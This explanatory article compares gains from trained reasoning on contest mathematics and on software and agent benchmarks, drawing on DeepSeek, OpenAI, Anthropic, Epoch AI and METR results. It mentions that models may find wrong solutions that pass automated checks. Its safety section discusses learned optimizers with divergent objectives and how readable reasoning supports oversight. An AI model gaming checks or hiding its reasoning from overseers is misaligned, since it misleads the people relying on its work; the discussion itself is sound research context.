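# How much trained reasoning improves AI on software and long agent tasks, compared with mathematics

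## What is a reasoning model, and why compare mathematics with agent work?

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, mostly through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. The chain of thought is ordinary text containing intermediate steps, checks and false starts. OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 scored among the top 500 US students on the AIME, a high-school contest that serves as a qualifier for the USA Math Olympiad. Customers are more likely to pay for repaired software or updated records than for contest answers. A model does these jobs as an agent, working in a loop of reasoning, tool calls and results until the task is done. Whether a written chain of thought helps as much with agent work as with mathematics depends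 on how these models compute.

### Why writing steps down adds computation

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To choose the next token, the model passes all the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below. The top layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the stack again. The number of layers never changes. A longer text gives each layer more to process in parallel, which makes the computation wider but no deeper, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task*.

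*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, measures that depth as the longest chain of elementary operations, each dependent on the one before, that fits between one token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the paper gives an upper bound of 11,322 + 20·log₂T steps, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the text adds only 20 steps, and at the model's maximum length the total is 11,662. A single weighted sum over a few thousand numbers uses a dozen of these steps, so the bound allows less computation than it might seem to.

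A language model can pass a result from its top layer back to its bottom layer only by writing it as a token. To write T tokens, the model runs T passes through its layers in sequence, and each pass can use the tokens written before it. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that with T such steps a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. Without these steps, it can compute only what a much weaker class of shallow circuits can.

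Someone tracking five cups through a long list of shuffles can always find where each cup ends up by writing down the arrangement after every shuffle. Under standard conjectures, no fixed number of parallel steps is enough once the list is long. He et al. trained small transformers on a problem of this kind with 60 possible shuffles. Models that wrote down the running arrangement solved every length from 8 to 128, but did no better than guessing when the experimenters erased what they had written. Models that wrote nothing down solved only short lists, and extra layers only increased the length at which they failed. Not every long computation behaves this way. Li et al. also tested modular addition, where the order of the terms does not matter and a shallow network can do the work in parallel.

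Nobody knows where real tasks fall between the cups example and the sum example. He and colleagues tested open reasoning models on AIME and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and found that erasing the chain lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. Evidently, the finished chain contained the answer in readable form, and the models had done the serial work while writing it. Because these models had learned to put their work in the chain, the drop from erasing it is probably larger than it would be for a model practiced in answering directly.

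### Training on answers that a program can check

Earlier chat models also reasoned step by step when a prompt asked them to. But according to an early 2025 essay from the research institute Epoch AI, prompting alone brought sharply diminishing returns as the chains of reasoning grew longer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changed that. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Developers of chat models commonly used a reward model, a second network that estimates how much people would like an answer. Tulu 3 replaced it with a program that checks whether the answer is correct.

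The Chinese company DeepSeek described the procedure at scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero began as a base model and saw no worked examples of human reasoning at this stage. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the key, or ran the code for a programming problem against test cases, and assigned a reward. A smaller set of rules rewarded the correct format. Training then made each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

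$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the 16 attempts. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer gets 0, and four attempts succeed. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

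The rewards did not depend on the reasoning's length or content. The reasoning grew longer anyway, and R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Late in the run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual lookup and games as domains where a program can check answers. It also warns that a model may find incorrect solutions that pass the check. This risk is greater for code than for contest mathematics, because a test suite covers only the cases its author thought of, while a wrong derivation seldom produces the right integer.

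Many reasoning models now have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model writes and may range from none or low to high or max. Experimenters can use it to vary how much a model reasons without changing the network. Even at "none", the model keeps what it learned from its rewarded attempts during training. Models without a reasoning mode may also have learned from other models' reasoning chains. Epoch AI's essay suggests this happened with Grok-3, whose non-reasoning version did well on the 2025 AIME.

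### A bug and a contest problem

An agent needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, runs its actions and returns the results. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*, describes a simple harness with a command line and tools for viewing and editing files. In each turn, the model can reason and then call a tool. The harness runs the call, adds the output and the remaining token budget to the text the model reads, and starts the next turn.

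One bug in that benchmark comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's username check accepted names that ended with a line break. An agent might search the project for the check, read the file, and find a pattern ending in `$`. In Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so the agent guesses that the pattern is causing the bug. It replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, and runs the tests. One fails because the same file has a second check, for a different alphabet, with the same pattern. The agent edits that one too, and the tests pass. It never had to think through more than a step or two before getting another result.

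A solver working on a contest problem gets no such results. For example, a problem in DeepSeek's report asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. Setting a = 7 makes the answer an integer, as on the AIME. Squaring, rearranging and squaring again then gives x⁴ − 14x² − x + 42 = 0, which factors into (x² + x − 6)(x² − x − 7) = 0. Only one of the four roots, x = 2, satisfies the original equation, so the answer is 2. The question contains everything the solver needs. A mistake in the second squaring would make every later line wrong, and the solver would have to catch it without help. An intermediate version of R1-Zero, working on the general problem, stopped partway through its derivation to recheck it from the start.

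An agent's commands are also tokens, so even an agent that writes no reasoning runs many forward passes in sequence and receives new information between them. A model that must answer an AIME problem immediately can do almost no sequential computation beyond one pass through its layers. This gives some reason to expect that going without written reasoning hurts agents less than it hurts models doing mathematics, but it doesn't show how much less.

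Epoch AI's essay predicted a gap for another reason, which was that feedback for training agents takes a lot of resources to obtain. It predicted that models would become superhuman at what it called pure reasoning tasks, where a program can check solutions with few resources, and that reliable computer-control agents would arrive significantly later. A smaller gain on agent work could therefore mean that the work needs less deliberation, or that developers had fewer good ways to train for it.

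### What the tests score

| Test | What the model does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| AIME and mock AIMEs | Solves a contest problem from its text | The final integer matches the key |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs a Python project from a bug report | The project's tests pass |
| tau2-bench | Serves a simulated customer, using tools and following a written policy | The case ends in the required state |
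| MCP-Atlas | Answers a request by calling tools on real servers | The final answer contains the required facts |

An AIME exam has 15 problems, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so evaluators usually average scores over repeated attempts. Mock AIMEs, such as those from the OTIS training program, are practice exams in the same format that add to the small supply of questions.

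The two tool-use tests rely less on long derivations and more on keeping track of details. In Sierra's tau2-bench, a second language model plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's rules and change the right records. Scale AI's MCP-Atlas connects the model to servers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside tools. The model has to pick the right tools and combine their results.

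Most published comparisons on software use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Its change must pass all of them, including some that fail until the bug is fixed and others that check that existing features still work. The fixes are small. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI, found that the reference fixes in its sample changed about 17 lines on average. METR measures AI progress by the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. In a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain call the benchmark one of the best public tests of coding agents, but limited to simple bug fixes in familiar projects. Scores also depend on the harness and other test settings. Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in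 February 2026, and performance improved significantly when it ran key models again.

OpenAI curated SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. The best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and that 59.4% of these problems had material flaws. Some tests required a function name that the bug report never mentions, and others checked behavior that it does not describe. The 138 problems were hard cases rather than a random sample, so that percentage does not apply to all 500 problems in the benchmark. Even so, the flawed problems, about 82 in all, make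 up 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5 to 10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, roughly three points above the best existing score.

Leading models had also memorized some of the answers. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce fixes or details of problem descriptions. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced the Django username fix, including the new pattern and the line numbers. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor but retracted that advice in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

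Both defects can hide a benefit from reasoning. A test that rejects correct solutions fails a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart alike, and a model that has memorized a fix doesn't need to work it out. Bad tests distort comparisons most when scores are near the top of the scale. They affect older, mid-range scores less, though memorization may have raised those too. AIME questions can also leak into training data, because they become public after each contest.

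### The safety reason for the question

Some safety researchers discuss limiting how much search or planning a trained system can do. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Training might produce an optimizer whose objective agrees with the developers' on familiar cases but differs elsewhere. The paper hypothesizes that penalizing computing time would make this less likely, because training would then favor ready-made rules of thumb over search at run time. How much useful capability such a limit would sacrifice depends on which tasks need deliberation. Developers could accept a tight limit and give up mainly hard mathematics if paid computer work needs little deliberation.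 But if that work needs as much as the AIME does, the limit would remove much of the systems' commercial value, and few developers would adopt it.

Search inside the network and reasoning in text call for different limits. Search inside the network happens in numerical activations that people cannot simply read, and it is limited by the fixed depth of a pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve some planning problems, which suggests that a network would struggle to do much planning in one pass. Written reasoning can continue until the token budget runs out, and it stores intermediate results, which Hubinger and colleagues expected to favor learned optimizers. But overseers can read it, even if it does not always give the true reasons for an answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore see a case for avoiding architectures,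 such as recurrent networks, that could carry out long serial computation that overseers cannot read. Setting reasoning effort to none removes only the text. The model can still do any search that fits within a single pass, and an agent can still work things out through its actions.

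## How much did the first reasoning models gain on mathematics and on software?

The first reasoning models came out between September 2024 and early 2025. Later models score far higher on both mathematics and software, but these early launches are why the gains on software first looked small. They also allow a comparison between each reasoning model and a similar model without reasoning training.

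| Model | Reasoning model? | AIME 2024 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | No | 9.3% | 33.2% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | Yes | 44.6% | 41.3% |
| o1 (December 2024) | Yes | 79.2% | 48.9% |
| o3 (announced December 2024) | Yes | 96.7% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | No | 39.2% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Yes | 79.8% | 49.2% |

The first two AIME scores come from OpenAI's launch post for o1, and GPT-4o's software score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). VentureBeat's *OpenAI opens its most powerful model o1 up to third party developers* reported OpenAI's figures for the December version of o1. The AIME score for o3 comes from *OpenAI announces new o3 model* (2024), and its software score comes from InfoQ's *OpenAI Announces ‘o3’ Reasoning Model*. DeepSeek published both scores for its model in *DeepSeek-R1*.

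From GPT-4o to the December version of o1, the AIME score rose by 70 percentage points and the software score by 16. The software scores are imprecise, though. OpenAI and DeepSeek both tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the same software harness, Agentless, and got 33.2% and 38.8%. That difference is nearly as large as R1's whole software gain over V3. Scores can vary far more between harnesses. OpenAI noted that the older GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on a smaller version of the benchmark, depending on the harness.

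The software score also depended on the version of o1. In its system card for o1, OpenAI reported 40.9% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly below o1-preview, but the version that developers received on December 17 scored 48.9%.

### Working through DeepSeek's pair

DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model and described how it trained both, so they are the easiest pair to examine. R1 scored 40.6 points higher than V3 on the AIME and 7.2 points higher on SWE-bench Verified.

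Percentage-point gains can mislead near the ends of the scale. A model at 95% can gain only five more points, however much it improves, and a model near 0% may improve a lot before it solves its first problem. On MATH-500, DeepSeek's R1 gained 7.1 points over V3, almost exactly its gain on SWE-bench Verified. But V3 already solved 90.2% of MATH-500, so the gain there removed nearly three quarters of the failures, compared with about an eighth on SWE-bench Verified.

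The odds ratio allows for this. The odds of success are the share of problems solved divided by the share failed. The odds ratio is the odds after a change divided by the odds before. On the AIME, V3's odds were 0.392/0.608, or about two successes for every three failures, while R1 had almost four successes for every failure.

$$\text{AIME: } \frac{0.798/0.202}{0.392/0.608} \approx 6.1 \qquad\qquad \text{SWE-bench Verified: } \frac{0.492/0.508}{0.420/0.580} \approx 1.3$$

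The gap remains after the correction. None of the four scores is near the top or bottom of the scale, and flawed tests do not explain the gap either. If neither model could solve any of the 16% of tasks in which OpenAI later found material flaws, R1's odds ratio on the remaining tasks would be 1.4.

The same calculation works for other tests in DeepSeek's table.

| Test | V3 | R1 | Gain in points | Odds ratio |
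|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% | 40.6 | 6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 90.2% | 97.3% | 7.1 | 3.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 36.2% | 65.9% | 29.7 | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 49.2% | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 3.7 | 1.2 |

The gain on contest programming was much more like the gain on mathematics than the gain on software repair. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, R1 had a rating of 2029 and V3 had 1134, so writing code did not in itself make the gain on software repair small. Contest problems are self-contained, like AIME questions.

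Even an odds ratio depends on the test as well as the size of the improvement. When a test's problems vary widely in difficulty, most are either already easy for the model or far too hard, so a better model changes the result on only a few. The same improvement therefore gives a smaller odds ratio than it would on a test whose problems are similar in difficulty.

### Complications in the pair

V3 already had some of the benefit of trained reasoning, so comparing it with R1 probably understates the mathematics gain. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 partly on data generated by an earlier model of the R1 series, a method known as distillation. In a trial on the previous model, V2.5, this raised the MATH-500 score from 74.6% to 83.2% and doubled the average length of an answer. V3's AIME score was more than four times GPT-4o's. R1-Zero, which began without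 distillation, multiplied its odds of success on the AIME by 19 during its training. DeepSeek gave no software score for the start of that run.

DeepSeek also allowed R1 to write longer answers, up to 32,768 tokens each, compared with 8,192 for V3 in the V3 report. V3's AIME and software scores are the same in the V3 and R1 papers, so DeepSeek probably reused the earlier results. Reasoning models need some of that extra length, but the comparison therefore measures the combined effect of training and longer answers.

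Even the seven points that R1 gained over V3 on software may not all come from long reasoning. R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, scored 43.2% on SWE-bench Verified, only about one point above V3. DeepSeek then made R1 in several stages, which added written examples, general conversation data and code engineering data to the reinforcement learning. R1 scored 6.0 points higher than R1-Zero on software but only 1.9 points higher on the AIME. Most of R1's advantage over V3 on software therefore appeared only with the added training, while R1-Zero already had nearly all of the advantage on mathematics. The comparison with V3 is imperfect because V3 had been through ordinary instruction training and R1-Zero had not. R1-Zero may have needed part of its reinforcement learning just to catch up with V3 at following a request to fix code.

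These software scores also don't measure how well the models work as agents, because they come from Agentless, a harness that takes the model through a fixed series of steps, such as finding the relevant code, proposing fixes and checking them. *Skywork-SWE* (2025), a paper on training software agents, lists results for the same models in OpenHands, a harness in which the model chooses its own actions. There V3 scored 32.4% and R1 34.0%, an odds ratio of less than 1.1. With 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about three points, so this result is compatible with no gain. A later version of V3, also without a long-reasoning mode, scored 38.8%.

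R1 was at a particular disadvantage in that harness because, as DeepSeek acknowledged, it could not use tools and was worse than existing models at producing output in a required structure. DeepSeek also said it had applied little large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering because the tests took so long to run. The small gain therefore reflects R1's training as much as the value of deliberation.

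### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

A model without reasoning training did as well on software as the early reasoning models. Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 16.0% on the 2024 AIME, according to the company's *Model Card Addendum*. R1 and the December version of o1, both released later, scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified but about five times as high on the AIME.

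Anthropic tested its model in a simple harness with a command line and a file editor, and tuned these tools with care. The harness does not explain the result, because DeepSeek tested the same model in a different harness, Agentless, and got 50.8%, slightly more than R1 scored under the same conditions.

The contrast is even sharper with Anthropic's smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which scored 40.6% on SWE-bench Verified, within a point of o1-preview, but only 5.3% on the AIME, where o1-preview scored 44.6%. Only o1-preview is a reasoning model, but the software scores alone don't distinguish the two.

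The Sonnet upgrade also shows how much a model could improve without reasoning training. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scored 33.4% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on the AIME. The new version, released four months later, scored 49.0% and 16.0%. The odds ratios are 1.9 and 1.8, so the improvement was about equally large on both tests. OpenAI's whole step from GPT-4o to the December o1, which added reasoning training, also had an odds ratio of 1.9 on software, but its odds ratio on the AIME was 37.

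Models without reasoning training could still reason during these tests. Anthropic asked Claude to think step by step on the AIME, and on software tasks the model could write down its thoughts between actions. Anthropic described one successful repair that took 12 steps, and said that many others took hundreds of turns and more than 100,000 tokens. Claude could therefore do a lot of serial computation on a bug, spread over many short turns. The launch scores compare models that had learned to reason at length with models that had not. They do not show what happens when the same model stops reasoning, which takes a separate experiment to measure.

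Anthropic left o1 out of the tables in its addendum, on the grounds that o1 spent extensive computation before responding and typical models did not. But in its launch announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), Anthropic said that Claude had beaten o1-preview on SWE-bench Verified.

### What o3 changed

OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024. It scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, 22.8 points above o1, and gained 17.5 points on the AIME. This was the first time software had the larger gain in points.

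Part of that reversal comes from the upper limit on AIME scores. With a score of 96.7%, o3 missed only one question out of 30, which left almost no room for a larger gain. The odds ratio for the step from o1 to o3 was 2.6 on software and nearly 8 on the AIME, but the AIME ratio would have been less than 4 if o3 had missed one more question. The software ratio is more reliable, and it is larger than the 1.9 for the entire step from GPT-4o to o1.

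*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an OpenAI paper, attributes the jump to reinforcement learning. It reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose 8.1 points from GPT-4o to o1-preview, 8.6 from o1-preview to o1 (the published scores differ by 7.6), and 22.8 from o1 to an early version of o3, which OpenAI had trained with much more compute. The paper concludes that better reasoning carries over from programming contests to practical software work. That is one plausible reading, and if it is right, the early gains were small because the first models had received little training.

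But OpenAI may have changed more than the amount of reinforcement learning between GPT-4o and o3. It did not say which base model it used for o3, and Epoch AI considers it very possible that this was GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o. A better base model would raise the software score even without reasoning, as the Sonnet upgrade did. OpenAI may also have trained o3 on different tasks, including more software work, and it is hard to separate the effect of that from the effect of longer reasoning.

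Test conditions varied as well. OpenAI gave the models in its paper five attempts at each task. According to the o1 system card, it averaged the success rate over the attempts that produced a patch, and counted a task as failed if none did. A model that sometimes failed to produce a patch could therefore score higher than if every attempt counted. OpenAI tested the o3 it released to the public in 2025 at high reasoning effort on 477 of the 500 tasks, according to *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*. Leaving out 23 tasks can raise a score near 70% by about three points at most, so the omission matters much less than the choice of base model.

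### Measuring the gain in compute

Another way to compare gains is to estimate how much more pretraining compute would have produced them. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and more compute at this stage reliably raises benchmark scores. In an analysis published almost a year after o1's release, Epoch AI used this relationship to estimate the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning models.

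The method starts with a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, for which there are estimates of training compute and scores on one benchmark. Epoch AI fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, that gives the expected score for any amount of compute. In its simplest form, with C for compute and k and m for the steepness and midpoint of the curve, it looks like this:

$$S(C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\log_{10} C - m)}}$$

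Epoch AI then takes the reasoning model's score and reads the curve backwards, to find the compute at which an ordinary model of the family would reach that score. Dividing by the compute that went into the non-reasoning model gives the gain:

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{S^{-1}(\text{score of the reasoning model})}{C_{\text{non-reasoning model}}}$$

GPT-4o would have needed roughly nine times its pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The reasoning training itself most likely added less than 20% to GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Epoch AI repeated the calculation on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark and on the OTIS Mock AIME, and with o1-preview and o3 in place of o1. Its central estimate was about 10 times the pretraining compute, with individual results between 1 and 100 times.

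Epoch AI's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, fell in the same range. The model can answer with or without extended thinking. Because both modes use the same network, Epoch AI could divide the gain with thinking by the gain without it to separate the effect of longer thinking from the effect of training. The two contributed about equally. Since the factors multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain would be about 3.2 from each. The separation is imperfect because Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 even with extended thinking off.

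This estimate also assumes that Claude 3.7 differs from Claude 3.5 only in its reasoning training. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* describes the standard mode as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the upgrade could include other changes. Anthropic also said it had optimized somewhat less for mathematics and programming contests and more for the tasks businesses use its models for.

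Epoch AI called its estimates highly uncertain, and gave several reasons:

- The gain depends on how long the reasoning model thinks, so no single number describes a model.
- There are few data points, and some scores may reflect leaked questions.
- Newer models also benefit from better pretraining methods. The fitted curve credits that progress to compute and so comes out too steep, which may make the gain from reasoning look too small.
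- A very large gain can imply a pretraining run for which not enough data exists.

Epoch AI did not attempt an estimate for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 because it had too few data points to fit a good curve. V3 had also been trained on output from an earlier version of R1, which would have made the result hard to interpret.

Epoch AI also compared reasoning and non-reasoning models beyond mathematics and science, using every benchmark in its collection with scores for both. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks, including GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken. On most of the others, they gained more than five points. Epoch AI warned that benchmarks tend to have closed questions with easily checked answers, which is where reasoning models do best. The share of jobs on which they improve may therefore be smaller than the share of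 benchmarks.

Nobody appears to have published a compute-equivalent gain for software agents, and such an estimate could change the comparison. If ten times the compute (the increase that k describes in the curve above) multiplied the odds of success by 6.1 on the AIME but only by 1.3 on SWE-bench Verified, R1's gains over V3 would be equivalent to the same tenfold increase on both tests. The gap in odds ratios would then show only that software scores respond slowly to any improvement. If software scores responded to compute as strongly as AIME scores, R1's software gain would be equivalent to only about 1.4 times the compute. The upgrade from the old Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the new one is some evidence against a slow response, because it multiplied the odds on both tests by similar amounts. But it is a single case, and Anthropic may have aimed the upgrade at software.

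## Did software and agent abilities speed up as much as mathematics?

Progress in software abilities also sped up, at about the time reasoning models arrived and by roughly the same factor as progress in mathematics. Comparing the launch scores of two models isn't enough to show this. Measuring a trend requires a scale that still separates models after years of progress, and leading models already score close to the maximum on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. For software, the best-known scale that measures a wider range of ability is METR's 50% time horizon.

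### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon to express AI abilities in human terms. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives AI agents the same instructions. A program scores the results. For most tasks, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times that successful people took, which reduces the effect of one very slow attempt compared with an ordinary mean. METR runs each model six times on each task.

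The next step is to fit a curve that predicts a model's success from the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original version as

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here t is the human time for a task and p(t) is the model's chance of completing it. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more able model, and β is the amount by which the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance the log odds are zero, so the horizon is h = 2^(α/β). In terms of h, the curve is

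$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\beta \log_2 (t/h)}}$$

On METR's tasks, β averages about 0.6. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would then complete 86% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It would complete 80% of tasks that take about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. GPT-5 is close to this pattern, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

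Under the formula, with β at 0.6, doubling a model's horizon multiplies its odds of success on any given task by 1.8, and increasing the horizon tenfold multiplies them by about 7. The gain on the AIME was similar, with DeepSeek's R1 having 6.1 times V3's odds of success.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a human expert would need, not the time the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

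METR also requires that a long task be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. METR's typical example of a multi-hour task is debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. Long tasks therefore involve many dependent steps, although an agent can take those steps through actions as well as written reasoning.

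### From minutes to a working week

| Model | Release | Reasoning model? | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | about 9 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | a little over 20 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | No | just under 30 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | about 5 hours |
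| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Yes | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | Yes | at least 16 hours |

The first five figures come from METR's original series. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed those for o3 and GPT-5 when GPT-5 came out. The later figures use a larger task set that METR introduced in January 2026, so small differences between the earlier and later figures mean little. The figures for the two Opus models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

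The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, had a slightly longer horizon than o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and a higher score on SWE-bench Verified. The longest horizon in the table roughly tripled in the five months from GPT-4o to that Sonnet, and tripled again in the six months from that Sonnet to o3. This is weak evidence, because it rests on two steps between models from different companies, but it suggests that software agents were already improving quickly before they had reasoning training. Every model in the table from o3 onward is a reasoning model, so the table allows no later comparison with models that lack reasoning training.

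Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Developers greatly increased reinforcement learning, but GPT-5's horizon was only slightly more than a quarter of that length. Progress in 2025 was faster than before, but there was no single large jump like the one on the AIME.

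The next jump came sooner than Cotra, who has since joined METR, expected. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon would grow from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, raised it to about 12 hours.

METR updated its time horizon chart on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the added tasks are much longer and sometimes more open-ended, and that models are still weaker at work that requires judgment. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person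 about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay from early 2026, had already estimated the faster rate from models released in 2024 and 2025. It also warned that the rate might apply only to coding, where AI companies concentrate much of their effort.

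### How far the scale can be trusted

The longest horizons depend on few measurements. METR's January 2026 task set had 228 tasks, none much longer than 30 hours, and METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% that had no usable human time. Only five of the 31 longest tasks had measured times, according to METR. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could already do most of the tasks and only a handful were hard enough to show its limit. METR first estimated the model's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes. Correcting a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026 lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR regards any horizon above 16 hours on the January task set as unreliable.

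Errors in the human times matter less for the growth rate than for the horizons themselves. METR's calculation treats each human time as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated it with several kinds of error included:

- Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%.
- Counting failed human attempts made the horizons 28 to 47% longer.
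- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Each of these changes moved the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but does not change the doubling time. An error that grows with the length of the task would change it. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, it would underestimate how long those tasks take an ordinary professional, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

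Changing the tasks moved METR's doubling-time estimate for recent models twice as far as any of ErnestScribbler's corrections did. When METR switched to its January 2026 task set, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, while the figure for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. The 165-day and 131-day estimates both have wide margins of error, so the drop may be partly noise.

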